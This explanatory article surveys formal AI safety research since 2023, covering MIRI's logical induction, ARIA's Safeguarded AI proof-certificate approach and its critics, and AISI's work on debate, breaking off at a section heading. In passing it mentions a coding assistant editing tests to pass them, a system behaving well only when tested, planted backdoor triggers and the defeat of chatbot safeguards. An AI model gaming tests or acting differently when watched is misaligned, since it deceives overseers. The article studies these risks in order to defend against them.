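# New funding for formal and theoretical AI safety research since 2023

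## Theory and experiment in alignment research before 2024

AI alignment is the study of how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. The UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body, defines it as developing systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". This is difficult because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a system until its outputs score well on some measure, but a system can score well in ways nobody wanted. For example, a programming assistant rewarded whenever the tests pass may learn to edit the tests.

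Theoretical alignment research mainly produces definitions, theorems and formal arguments about AI systems. Experimental alignment research measures trained models or intervenes on them. In the years before 2024, the field moved much further towards experiment. Since then, two British public programmes have funded formal verification, complexity theory and other mathematics, a change that can be interpreted in at least three ways.

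### A theorem and an experiment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, was for years the organisation most closely associated with agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealised agents reason, decide and hold goals. One example of this work is *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which starts from a gap in probability theory. The theory works well for uncertainty about the world, such as how a coin will land, but poorly for uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B). Let B be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a perfect Bayesian reasoner must be at least as sure of B as of 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner with limited time,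 such as a computer that has not yet run the calculation, cannot be that sure.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell that share for 50 cents. A slow process produces proofs one after another while traders bet against the reasoner. Each trader's strategy must be computable in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

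Suppose a computer program will print a single number, and a reasoner sets prices for two shares, one that pays $1 if the program prints 0 and one that pays $1 if it prints 1. At most one share can pay out. If the reasoner prices each at 70 cents, a trader can sell one of each for $1.40 and gain at least 40 cents whatever the program prints. If the reasoner kept pricing such pairs this way for one program after another, the trader's winnings would grow without limit. A logical inductor must therefore learn to price these pairs at about a dollar or less in total, and it learns this before it has run the programs. Similarly, if the share for "this digit of π is a 7" stays at 30 cents, a trader who keeps selling it earns about 20 cents a share on average, so the price has to settle near 10 cents, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits.

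Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many other desirable properties follow from the same criterion, including accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, but called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". They acknowledged that it wastes computing power, does not choose what to think about, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. Practical use was not the main aim, however. The argument for agent foundations was that designers who cannot say what good reasoning would be for a machine with limited time will make mistakes they cannot notice, and that in a powerful enough system a small mistake could be beyond repair.

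Experimental alignment research, by contrast, tests methods on trained models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) is an example from long after the shift described here. In it, AI agents try to fix a known alignment failure in a target model. Four agents first compile a survey of earlier methods. Five more, all running on the language model Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each picks a method, writes it up as a short paper, waits for a monitor to approve the code and trains the target model within a fixed budget. A separate evaluator scores the result, keeping some of the test data hidden from the agents. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stop improving, and the best method on the leaderboard wins.

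Handing the research itself to machines is unusual, but it produces the standard result of experimental work, a score for a particular model on a particular test. The score describes a real system, but it doesn't show whether the same method would work on the next model, or on a failure that nobody has yet characterised. By contrast, the theorems about logical induction hold for every reasoner that meets its definition, though it is unclear whether any system that people build comes close to meeting it.

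### The move towards experiment

By 2022 the two kinds of work had become recognisably separate literatures. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024)

In a survey, Kirchner and colleagues sorted alignment writing into five clusters. Their "foundational" cluster contained the theoretical work, which covered agent foundations, the incentives a training set-up gives a system, and whether different learners arrive at the same concepts. Work on language models, adversarial training and interpretability (the attempt to read what happens inside a trained network) fell outside this cluster, as did work on agents trained in simulated or real environments.

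Researchers moved from theory towards experiment partly because they now had something to study. In 2016, a researcher worried about machines that mislead their overseers had no such machine to examine and could do little except define one. Large language models follow instructions, write code and sometimes mislead, and a researcher with access to one can run an experiment and get an answer within weeks. Theory offered no comparable feedback. A theorem about an idealised reasoner stays true whether or not any neural network resembles that reasoner, and nobody had a good way to measure the resemblance. A sceptic could add that nobody had shown that earlier formal accounts of perfect reasoning helped to predict or repair a fault in a working AI system.

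Proof was also rare in the wider field of AI. Dalrymple (2023), in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. This is a keyword count across all of AI, so it is only a loose guide to how rare proof was in alignment research.

MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013. In 2017 it turned to new projects that it said relied much more on hands-on programming, and it kept most of that work private. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that these projects had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in them to keep them as their main effort. Soares did not know whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory,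 but he said the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left.

The abandoned project was an attempt to find new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks. MIRI continued to support agent foundations on a smaller scale, so it is not quite right to read the decision as an admission that agent foundations had failed, as people sometimes do. In the same document, MIRI praised new theoretical work, including Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a framework for a learner whose hypotheses may all be wrong.

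MIRI made a larger change in January 2024, when its strategy update put policy and public communication ahead of research. It judged that, relative to what alignment required, "not much progress has been made to date" at MIRI or elsewhere. MIRI's *April 2024 newsletter* (2024) called policy and communication its "new top priority". The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in time.

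Theory lost its best-known sponsor when MIRI left, but MIRI had not concluded that experiments were the better approach. It thought that most of the field, including the experimenters, was working on topics beside the core difficulties. Its decision also depended heavily on how soon it expected artificial general intelligence (roughly, a machine as capable as a person at every kind of task), because a group that expects to have thirty years has much less reason to give up on slow work. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median expectation was nine years.

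In a dissent attached to the update, Lisa Thiergart argued that research was MIRI's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more empirical staff as well as theoretical frameworks drawn from agent foundations. One reader replied to MIRI that perhaps only ten to twenty people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. That seems a fair point, though it gives no reason to expect a breakthrough.

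### Three branches of mathematics

The newer funding supports work that uses branches of mathematics developed outside alignment research. Formal verification means proving, in a form a machine can check, that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. For a lift, the specification might be that it never moves with its doors open. An engineer who tested the lift by riding it a thousand times would miss a fault that appears only when two people press buttons at the same instant. To verify it, she describes every state the controller can be in and every step it can take from each, then proves that no sequence of steps leads to the lift moving with its doors open. The proof covers journeys that nobody has taken, but it does not cover a broken door sensor if her description assumed that the sensor works.

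Complexity theory is the study of what can be computed or checked with limited time, memory or interaction. A sudoku puzzle may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute. Interaction can let a checker verify even more. For example, a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend insists that one is red and the other green. She can test this by putting the balls behind her back, swapping them or not as she pleases, then showing them again and asking whether she swapped them. A friend who is bluffing has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore give her good reason to believe that the balls differ in colour, even though she cannot see the difference.

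Learning theory is the mathematics of what a learner will infer from data and how well it will generalise. Suppose a spam filter chooses among 1,000 candidate rules and keeps one that has made no mistakes on the messages seen so far. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than 5% of messages. The probability that a given bad rule makes no mistakes on 225 independent messages is at most 0.95²²⁵, or about one in 100,000. There are at most 1,000 bad rules, so the chance that any of them makes no mistakes is below 1%. After 225 messages, the owner can therefore be 99% confident that the chosen rule errs on no more than 5% of messages. This guarantee assumes that future messages come from the same source as past ones, so it fails if spammers change their habits. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that meet situations unlike their training.

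### Two programmes and three readings

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI with a headline budget of £59 million. The programme grew out of Dalrymple's argument, published on 23 November 2023, that testing alone will not be reliable enough for very capable systems, but that proofs checked against mathematical models of the world might be. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project came later and has a wider remit. The UK government put the fund at over £15 million in its press release of 30 July 2025, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*; the institute now puts it at over £27 million. ARIA is among the project's backers, so the two programmes are not wholly independent signs of a trend.

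The Alignment Project supports experiments as well as theory. Two of its advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, give provable guarantees as their reason for supporting it. But its advisory board also includes a psychologist, and at launch the project offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits for technical experiments.

On the partial-reversal view, theory lost ground until about 2023 and has since recovered some of it. Public bodies now spend far more on mathematical AI safety research than MIRI ever did; MIRI expected to spend a little over $7.4 million in all of 2020. People who hold the different-theory view agree that the money is real, but think it has brought in verification and complexity theory from mainstream computer science rather than reviving the earlier work. They think the study of idealised agents remains about where MIRI left it.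 On the no-reversal view, experiment is still growing across the field as a whole. The British programmes are a modest exception, and even they may be shifting towards applications and trained models.

Much of the disagreement depends on theory's share of total spending. That share can fall even as spending on theory rises, if spending on experiments rises faster, and any estimate of it depends on how one divides a mixed fund like the Alignment Project. It also matters whether the programmes have stayed with theory since their launch, because a founding document records only an intention, and ARIA has since cancelled one part of its original plan. A large and lasting share would count against the no-reversal view, but it would not show whether this is the same kind of theory as before, so it could not decide between the other two views. Deciding between them requires examining what the theorems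 are about and whether they can be tested against a real system, which critics said earlier theorems could not be.

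## The case for proofs checked against a model of the world

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to verify advanced AI much as an engineer verifies a lift, although the world the AI would act in is far harder to describe. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed that a powerful AI should act only through a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper would require a proof that the AI will stay within agreed limits, and would check that proof before the AI could affect anything.

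In May 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) described a wider family of such proposals. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from a world model and a safety specification. The paper's seventeen co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Several of the co-authors had already proposed versions of this design separately, and they credit the Bletchley summit on AI safety with showing them how similar their plans were.

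### What testing cannot rule out

Most AI developers rely on testing. In an evaluation, they ask a model a fixed list of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can. Either method can reveal a fault, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

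Ruling out rare disasters by testing would take far more trials than anyone can run. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, from which one might conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of covering a million miles without one. To be 95% confident, the tester needs about three million miles without a failure. To be as confident that a disaster happens no more than once in a billion uses, the tester needs about three billion trials without one.

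These figures also assume that real use will resemble the test, but it may not. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. People who want to misuse a system will look for inputs that nobody tried. A developer could use cryptography to plant a trigger that is extremely hard to find from outside the system. The biggest worry for advanced AI is that a system that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during tests.

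Dalrymple wanted to replace the sample of cases with a guarantee that, in every one of the infinitely many conditions the AI might meet in use, the probability that it behaves unsafely is at most p. No finite list of questions can establish this without further assumptions, but a proof can, given a mathematical description of those conditions.

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with cutting the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade. This history supports their call for theory in AI safety better than their call for proof, since bridge engineers work with estimates and generous safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using inexpensive tests now and adding stronger guarantees as they become feasible.

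### World model, specification and verifier

Suppose an AI controls the batteries on an electricity grid. The world model is a mathematical description of everything relevant that the AI's commands might affect, such as the charge in each battery, the demand for power and the load on the cables. Without a world model, a proof can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs. Such a proof might show that a small error in a sensor reading never changes the command much, but it could not show that a hospital keeps its power, because that depends on what happens after the AI issues the command.

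A world model has to handle two sorts of uncertainty. The modeller can put a probability on some events, such as rain tomorrow. For others, she knows only a range of possibilities and has no good basis for weighting them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, so the model must allow for everything in the range. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A simulator that a neural network has learned and nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still.

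The specification states which outcomes are acceptable. One example in Dalrymple's thesis can be put in words as follows:

P(someone comes to harm when the AI acts, and would not have done if the AI had done nothing) < 1/10,000

Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing excludes accidents that would have happened anyway from the harm attributed to the AI. But the result depends heavily on how "doing nothing" is defined. If it means leaving the grid without any control, nearly everyone would suffer in the resulting blackout, and the formula would excuse almost any harm the AI did. The designer of a grid controller would need a different baseline, such as the control system already in place.

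The verifier then establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world model. In the original plan, a powerful AI searches for the proof and writes it out as a proof certificate, which a much simpler program checks. People have to trust this checker, which can be a few hundred lines of code written by a person, but they do not have to understand or trust the AI that found the proof.

A guarantee in this sense can allow for some chance of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues place verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1. At level 9, the verifier gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within the world model. Level 8 covers unfinished searches that come with a formula for how much they have left unexamined. They consider anything below level 8 too weak for a strong guarantee, even a method that would find every fault if it could run forever.

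They also see political advantages. Regulators and the public can read a specification and argue about it, which they cannot do with the numbers inside a neural network. Rival states or companies could check one another's certificates without trusting one another, much as nuclear treaties have relied on inspection. Developers can also reuse a good world model and specification for the next AI system, so safety takes less work over time.

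### From human experts to a working controller

Dalrymple's workflow starts with groups of stakeholders discussing which risks they will accept. A language model turns their conclusions into proposed changes to a formal specification. Other language models talk to scientists, read papers and analyse data to propose changes to the world model. All these proposals go into a shared version control system, like those programmers use to track edits to code, and human reviewers audit each one before it takes effect.

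A training process then produces the controller. It resembles reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a score, but it also aims for a controller with provable properties. When the proof search finds a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, that situation is added to the training data. The controller is used only after this cycle has produced a certificate that the checker accepts. Dalrymple limited the AI models that help people write the world model to roughly human ability, but allowed the AI working on the proofs to be far more capable. This makes sense if a human reviewer has to follow and check the work on the world model, while the proofs go to a checker that rejects any invalid proof regardless of the AI's ability.

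For some systems nobody will find a proof that covers all future behaviour, so the thesis includes a version that checks each action before it is taken. The main controller is paired with a cautious backup used only to bring the system back to safety. Before every action, a verifier must confirm that the backup could still do this afterwards. If the verifier rejects the action or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the check on the previous action has already shown that it can recover from the current state. The main controller can then be as complicated as its designers like, because the proof covers only the next step and the backup.

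The programme hoped to demonstrate all this in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing a grid, managing a supply chain or designing clinical trials. Its larger aim was to change the choices facing the states and companies that build AI. Dalrymple modelled two rivals who each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI, on a scale where an accident is worth 0 and winning the race with well-behaved mainstream AI is worth 1. If both choose the safe design, each expects 0.66. A rival who switches to mainstream AI expects 0.51, so neither has a reason to switch. But if one rival chooses mainstream AI, the other expects 0.28 from doing the same and 0.08 from choosing the safe design. Each rival will therefore choose the safe design if it expects the other to.

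That result depends heavily on the assumption that mainstream AI has a 50% chance of ending in an accident, compared with 0.6% for the safe design. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident estimate and did not derive it from evidence. With his other numbers unchanged, defection becomes the better choice once the chance of an accident with mainstream AI falls below about a third. Leaders who put that chance at 10% would have no selfish reason to wait for the safe design, even if their rivals did.

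### A certificate worked through

A small example shows what a certificate contains. Suppose a whole number x measures how close a battery is to overheating. It starts at 0, and at each step it goes up by 1 with probability 0.4 or down by 1 with probability 0.6. The battery catches fire if x ever reaches 10. The specification requires the chance of a fire, over an unlimited time, to be below 2%.

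The certificate is the formula V(x) = 1.5^(x−10). V is never negative, and it equals 1 at the danger line. When x goes up by 1, V grows by a factor of 1.5, and when x goes down by 1, V shrinks by the same factor. The expected value of V after one step is therefore

0.4 × 1.5 × V(x) + 0.6 × V(x) ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 V(x) + 0.4 V(x) = V(x).

So V stays the same on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler starts with V(0) = 1.5^(−10) pounds, or about 1.7 pence, can never go into debt and leaves the table if she reaches £1. If she reached £1 more than 1.7% of the time, she would finish with more than 1.7 pence on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance that the battery ever catches fire is therefore at most 1.7%, and the specification holds.

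Mathematicians call a quantity that stays level or falls on average a supermartingale. To check this certificate, a program must confirm that V is never negative, that it equals 1 at the danger line and that the line of arithmetic above is correct. That arithmetic covers every possible state and runs of any length, which no number of simulated runs could do. Finding V was harder than checking it, though here the number 1.5 is just 0.6 divided by 0.4. For a realistic system with many interacting variables, controlled by a neural network, engineers can train a second neural network to serve as V and have the verifier search for states where its expected value rises.

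### The language the theory projects are building

The battery example needed one variable and one kind of randomness. A real power grid involves currents that change continuously, switches that are on or off, random weather, and software. Engineers describe each of these in a different mathematical language, and these languages are hard to combine. Dalrymple wanted one framework that could include them all, so that a change in one model would carry through to the others. A lockdown during an epidemic, for instance, changes the demand for electricity. He did not want to fix a list of the kinds of things in the world in advance, because he accepted the lesson of early AI that any such list soon proves too short.

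ARIA divided the programme into Technical Areas and assigned the theory to TA1.1. The project list on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has 22 entries, and at least nine of the titles name category theory or one of its standard tools. Category theory describes a subject through objects and the arrows between them, where an arrow from A to B and an arrow from B to C always combine into an arrow from A to C. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's revised thesis, Ammann writes that the programme chose category theory because circuits, computer programs and engineers' flow charts are all diagrams in this sense, so one theory of diagrams could support all of them and explain what happens when two are joined.

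Sam Staton's project at Oxford applies categorical probability, in which each arrow is a random process. Suppose an epidemic leads to a lockdown with probability 0.2, and the grid overloads with probability 0.05 in a lockdown and 0.01 otherwise. Combining the two arrows gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.01, a 1.8% chance of overload. If epidemiologists will say only that the chance of a lockdown is between 0.1 and 0.5, the chance of overload ranges from 1.4% to 3%, and a conservative proof has to use 3%.

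Fabio Zanasi's project at University College London studies string diagrams, which show processes as boxes connected by wires. The epidemic is one box and the grid is another, and the wire between them carries information about a lockdown. If the diagrams' exact rules allow one to be redrawn as another, both describe the same process. A drawing that a grid engineer can read can therefore also be a step in a proof. Mirco Giacobbe's project at Birmingham aims to extend certificates like the one for the battery to temporal logic, which expresses statements about order and time, such as "whenever the battery overheats, it later cools down".

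One of the mathematical difficulties is that probability and Knightian uncertainty do not combine neatly, because the order matters. Suppose an opponent wins by naming the side of a coin that lands face up. He wins half the time if he chooses before the toss, and always if he chooses after seeing it. For the same reason, swapping two unrelated lines of a model can change its meaning, which programmers want to avoid. Dalrymple included how to repair this in his list of open questions. He also noted that two groups had independently found much the same structure for combining the two kinds of uncertainty, one in theoretical computer science and the other in infra-Bayesianism, which came out of older work on agent foundations.

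ARIA asked these 22 projects for a single dissertation-length document defining the languages for world models, specifications and certificates. Training a controller for a complex system and proving it safe was the task of the programme's machine-learning part, the original TA2, which ARIA later cancelled. It is therefore fair to judge the theory projects by their definitions, but definitions cannot show that the whole workflow produces a controller anyone would want to use.

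### When the model is wrong

If the battery's true chance of moving up is 0.45 instead of 0.4, the chance of a fire is about 13%, nearly eight times what the certificate allows. If the true chance is 0.5, a fire is certain sooner or later. The proof contains no mistake in either case, and the checker would still accept it, because the proof is about a model in which the chance of moving up is 0.4.

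Dickson's main complaint in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that engineers have never had a proof about how a machine will behave in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20% of that risk, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of it.

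Dickson's claim that advocates expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero is less convincing. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that the approach needs only a limit on the probability of harm, and the definition in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper supports him. The harder question is whether such a limit can be both true and low enough to be useful.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper and later the director of ARIA's programme, addressed that question in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that the temperature is below 50 degrees, and a proof that relies only on that limit will hold at any temperature below it. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes everything that might really happen and perhaps other things too.

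Assuming less about the battery weakens the guarantee. Suppose the engineer will say only that the chance of moving up is at most 0.45 and may vary from step to step. She can replace 1.5 in the certificate with 0.55 ÷ 0.45, or about 1.22, so that the expected value of V stays level or falls for every probability up to 0.45. Her new limit on the chance of a fire is 13%, which is valid but too high for the specification. If she redesigns the battery so that the danger line is 20 steps away, the limit drops to 1.8%. But if she can say only that the probability is at most 0.5, the certificate is useless, because the limit is 100% wherever she puts the line.

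One reader of Ammann's reply thought it laughable to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible. That objection seems too strong for batteries and aircraft controls, since engineers can measure their components and add a margin, but it is much more plausible for people. Another reader asked how anyone would overapproximate human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing each person's possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe whichever one occurs. But if the AI gives advice, a realistic list will include misunderstanding it or acting on it recklessly, so either the proof fails or the modeller has to leave those behaviours out.

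Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI might verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that this would require simulating the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, one of the most advanced biological simulations covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, said that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

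A commenter on Dickson's post objected that the real proposal was narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues do also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This requires no simulation of a body, and for a fixed list of known sequences it is an ordinary software and hardware problem. But the broader proposal still needs its own defence, because the two offer very different protection. A machine that refuses everything on a list may still make a dangerous virus that nobody has listed.

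Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally that an AI able to overpower humanity would have to plan reliably in the real world, so accurate models of the world must be possible. This doesn't show that such models would be adequate for verification, which requires a model that covers every plan rather than just one that works for an attacker. An AI's knowledge of the world may also take a form that no human can audit, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and readable. They argue more convincingly that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and that building a world model at least requires people to write those assumptions down where others can challenge them.

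Small errors also add up. If a model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99% over ten steps and 37% over a thousand. Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods, and Ammann accepts that it is an open question how long they can last. She proposes verifying the system again at short intervals and switching to the backup if no new proof arrives in time.

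A monitor can also compare what happens with what the model predicts. After 50 steps the battery should be about 10 below its starting point, so a reading of 5 above it would be a good reason to switch to the backup. Monitoring is useful even with a guarantee, because every such guarantee holds only while the model fits, and a monitor can detect when it no longer does. The reader who dismissed overapproximations approved of monitoring but overlooked this condition in saying that a real guarantee would make it pointless. Monitoring works only if trouble builds up gradually and there is a safe state to return to. A grid or an aircraft often meets both conditions, but a monitor could do little about a virus that has already left the laboratory.

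### What a specification leaves out

Even a perfect world model would not help if the specification omitted some kind of harm. A commenter on Dickson's post gave an example that involves no biology. A programmer can prove that her code never runs two motors in opposite directions. But suppose she must prove that it will never, through a series of ordinary requests, set off an undiscovered bug in a database somewhere on the internet. Any general statement of that requirement would have to cover everything the program might affect, including faults that nobody knows about. She could require the program to affect nothing, but then it would be useless.

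Replacing "harm" with something easier to measure causes problems too. A hospital that wants healthier patients might track how many go home within a week, but that number may stop reflecting their health once managers make it a target. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this problem, often called Goodhart's law, and add that a powerful AI makes it worse because it will search harder for ways to meet the letter of the specification. The AI could instead learn the specification from human behaviour, but they note that different sets of preferences can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data, and that the result is usually another neural network that nobody can interpret.

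Their best answer is to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than each part. Nobody can write down in logic what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so nobody can specify a correct pedestrian detector. It is much easier to specify that a car keeps a safe distance from anything in the road. Some useful specifications are easier still, such as that nobody can log into a computer without the right credentials. These specifications cover narrow tasks, and the further an AI's work extends beyond them, the more the guarantee depends on somebody having anticipated the right harms.

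AI may help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two versions differ. Dickson agreed in 2024 that AI would probably speed up theorem proving, but he saw little sign that it would do the same for modelling and specification. Ammann acknowledges a similar imbalance in the revised thesis, writing that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme therefore also pays for tools that help people draft and question them.

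### Large networks and real machines

The AI itself remains hard to verify, because the numbers inside a trained neural network have no obvious meaning and verification has worked best on programs that people wrote with some structure in mind. Chip designers still use random tests on large designs after proving facts about the smaller parts. Ammann concedes in the 2026 thesis that it may not be feasible to prove directly that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. She is more hopeful about certificates like V, which a machine can learn and a small program can check.

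Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are fundamental. In continuing work, Young reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving NP-complete problems, although a proposed solution is quick to check. The result therefore restricts finding proofs more than checking them, and Dalrymple's plan already leaves the search to the most powerful AI available. But it does mean nobody can promise that the search will succeed.

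Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the paper, replied to Dickson that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify instead of having to verify whatever they are given. The backup controller is an example, since the proof avoids the large network almost entirely. Another method is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this may be harder than building a world model, just as the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. But a system that is easy to verify may perform worse than one that is not. The original TA2 was meant to test whether a certified controller could outperform uncertified ones in simulation.

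Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a machine is the one described in the proof. The buyer of a DNA synthesiser can check the certificate on a laptop, but not whether the factory changed a circuit. The user of an online chatbot cannot see which program is answering. This weakens the claim that rivals could rely on one another's certificates without trusting each other, because they would also need inspections or tamper-proof hardware. Ammann's revised thesis lists this as an open problem.

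Most of these objections are weaker when the thing to be verified is software. In one of Dalrymple and colleagues' examples, an AI translates a program from the language C into Rust, which prevents many common security faults. The specification is that the new program does the same as the old one and lacks certain listed vulnerabilities. The world model consists of the inputs the program may receive and the powers an attacker is assumed to have. Because the proof is about the code, nobody has to simulate a cell, predict a voter's behaviour or understand the network that wrote the translation. Hatfield-Dodds, who is scornful about the biology, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. ARIA has since made cybersecurity the first focus of the programme's applications.

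## The case for theorems about overseeing stronger AI systems

Software suits verification because people can specify what a program must do. Nobody can write such a specification for sound legal advice or a good research plan, so developers train AI on these tasks with feedback from people. That works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight means finding ways for people or weaker AI systems to judge and train AI on work they cannot check directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) funds mathematical research on these methods through the Alignment Project. This research studies the rules people use to judge an AI's answers, whereas ARIA's projects try to describe the world an AI acts in.

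### Why AISI wants theorems

AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, one part of the Alignment Project's research agenda, argues that "high-assurance alignment will require formal guarantees" as well as observation. A theorem could show under what conditions an oversight method rewards the behaviour people want, prove that a method can never work, or set an upper limit on how often it fails. AISI also hopes for new concepts like entropy, a measure of the information in a message, which made problems about communication far easier once it was defined.

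In experiments, researchers can score an oversight method only on questions whose answers they already know, but developers will want to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. A theorem can cover both kinds of question if its assumptions hold for both.

Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent a method called debate in 2018, later worked on it at AISI. He and three colleagues there wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which outlines how a developer might one day argue that an AI system is safe. They describe it as the first such outline based mainly on theory about training, since earlier ones relied on test results.

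The Alignment Project says it deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. It describes some in much more detail than others, and AISI's *Our priority research areas* says this is largely because of what AISI and its collaborators have worked on so far. The agenda contains ten open problems about debate protocols, most of them about a protocol that Irving helped design. AISI is therefore partly asking outsiders to improve its own staff's method, which is a reasonable use of a grant but not independent evidence that the method is promising.

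### How debate works

In a debate, one AI system defends an answer, a second attacks it, and a weaker judge decides who wins. Training rewards the winner. Researchers hope the second system can point out a mistake in the answer that the judge would never have found alone.

Suppose an AI bookkeeper claims that a company's 1,024 receipts add up to £600,000, when the true total is £590,000. The judge has time to read only one receipt. The bookkeeper must first divide the receipts into four piles of 256 and state a total for each. The judge checks that the four figures add up to £600,000. Since the true total is lower, at least one figure must be wrong, and the second AI points to a wrong one. The bookkeeper then divides that pile into four piles of 64, and the debate continues through piles of 16 and 4 to a single receipt. After five steps, the judge reads that receipt and sees that the bookkeeper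 misstated it. The judge has followed only one branch of a tree with 4⁵ = 1,024 leaves. If the bookkeeper had been honest, every figure would have been right, and the second AI could not have led the judge to a false one.

The last step can be any question that a person can answer reliably, such as whether one sentence in a contract is ambiguous. Debate can in principle settle enormous questions because the length of the branch matters much more than the size of the tree. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a 2018 proof by Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei that debate with optimal play can answer any question in PSPACE when the judge works in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

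For example, a program with 300 bits of memory can pass through 2³⁰⁰ different states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. To defend a claim about the program's final state, the first debater writes down the state halfway through, which takes only 300 bits, and the second debater disputes either the first half or the second. After 300 such halvings, a single step remains, and the judge can check it by hand.

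The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never errs on the final step. In the bookkeeping example, the second AI has to know which pile is wrong. In the program example, it has to know the correct state after 2²⁹⁹ steps, which no physical computer could work out.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

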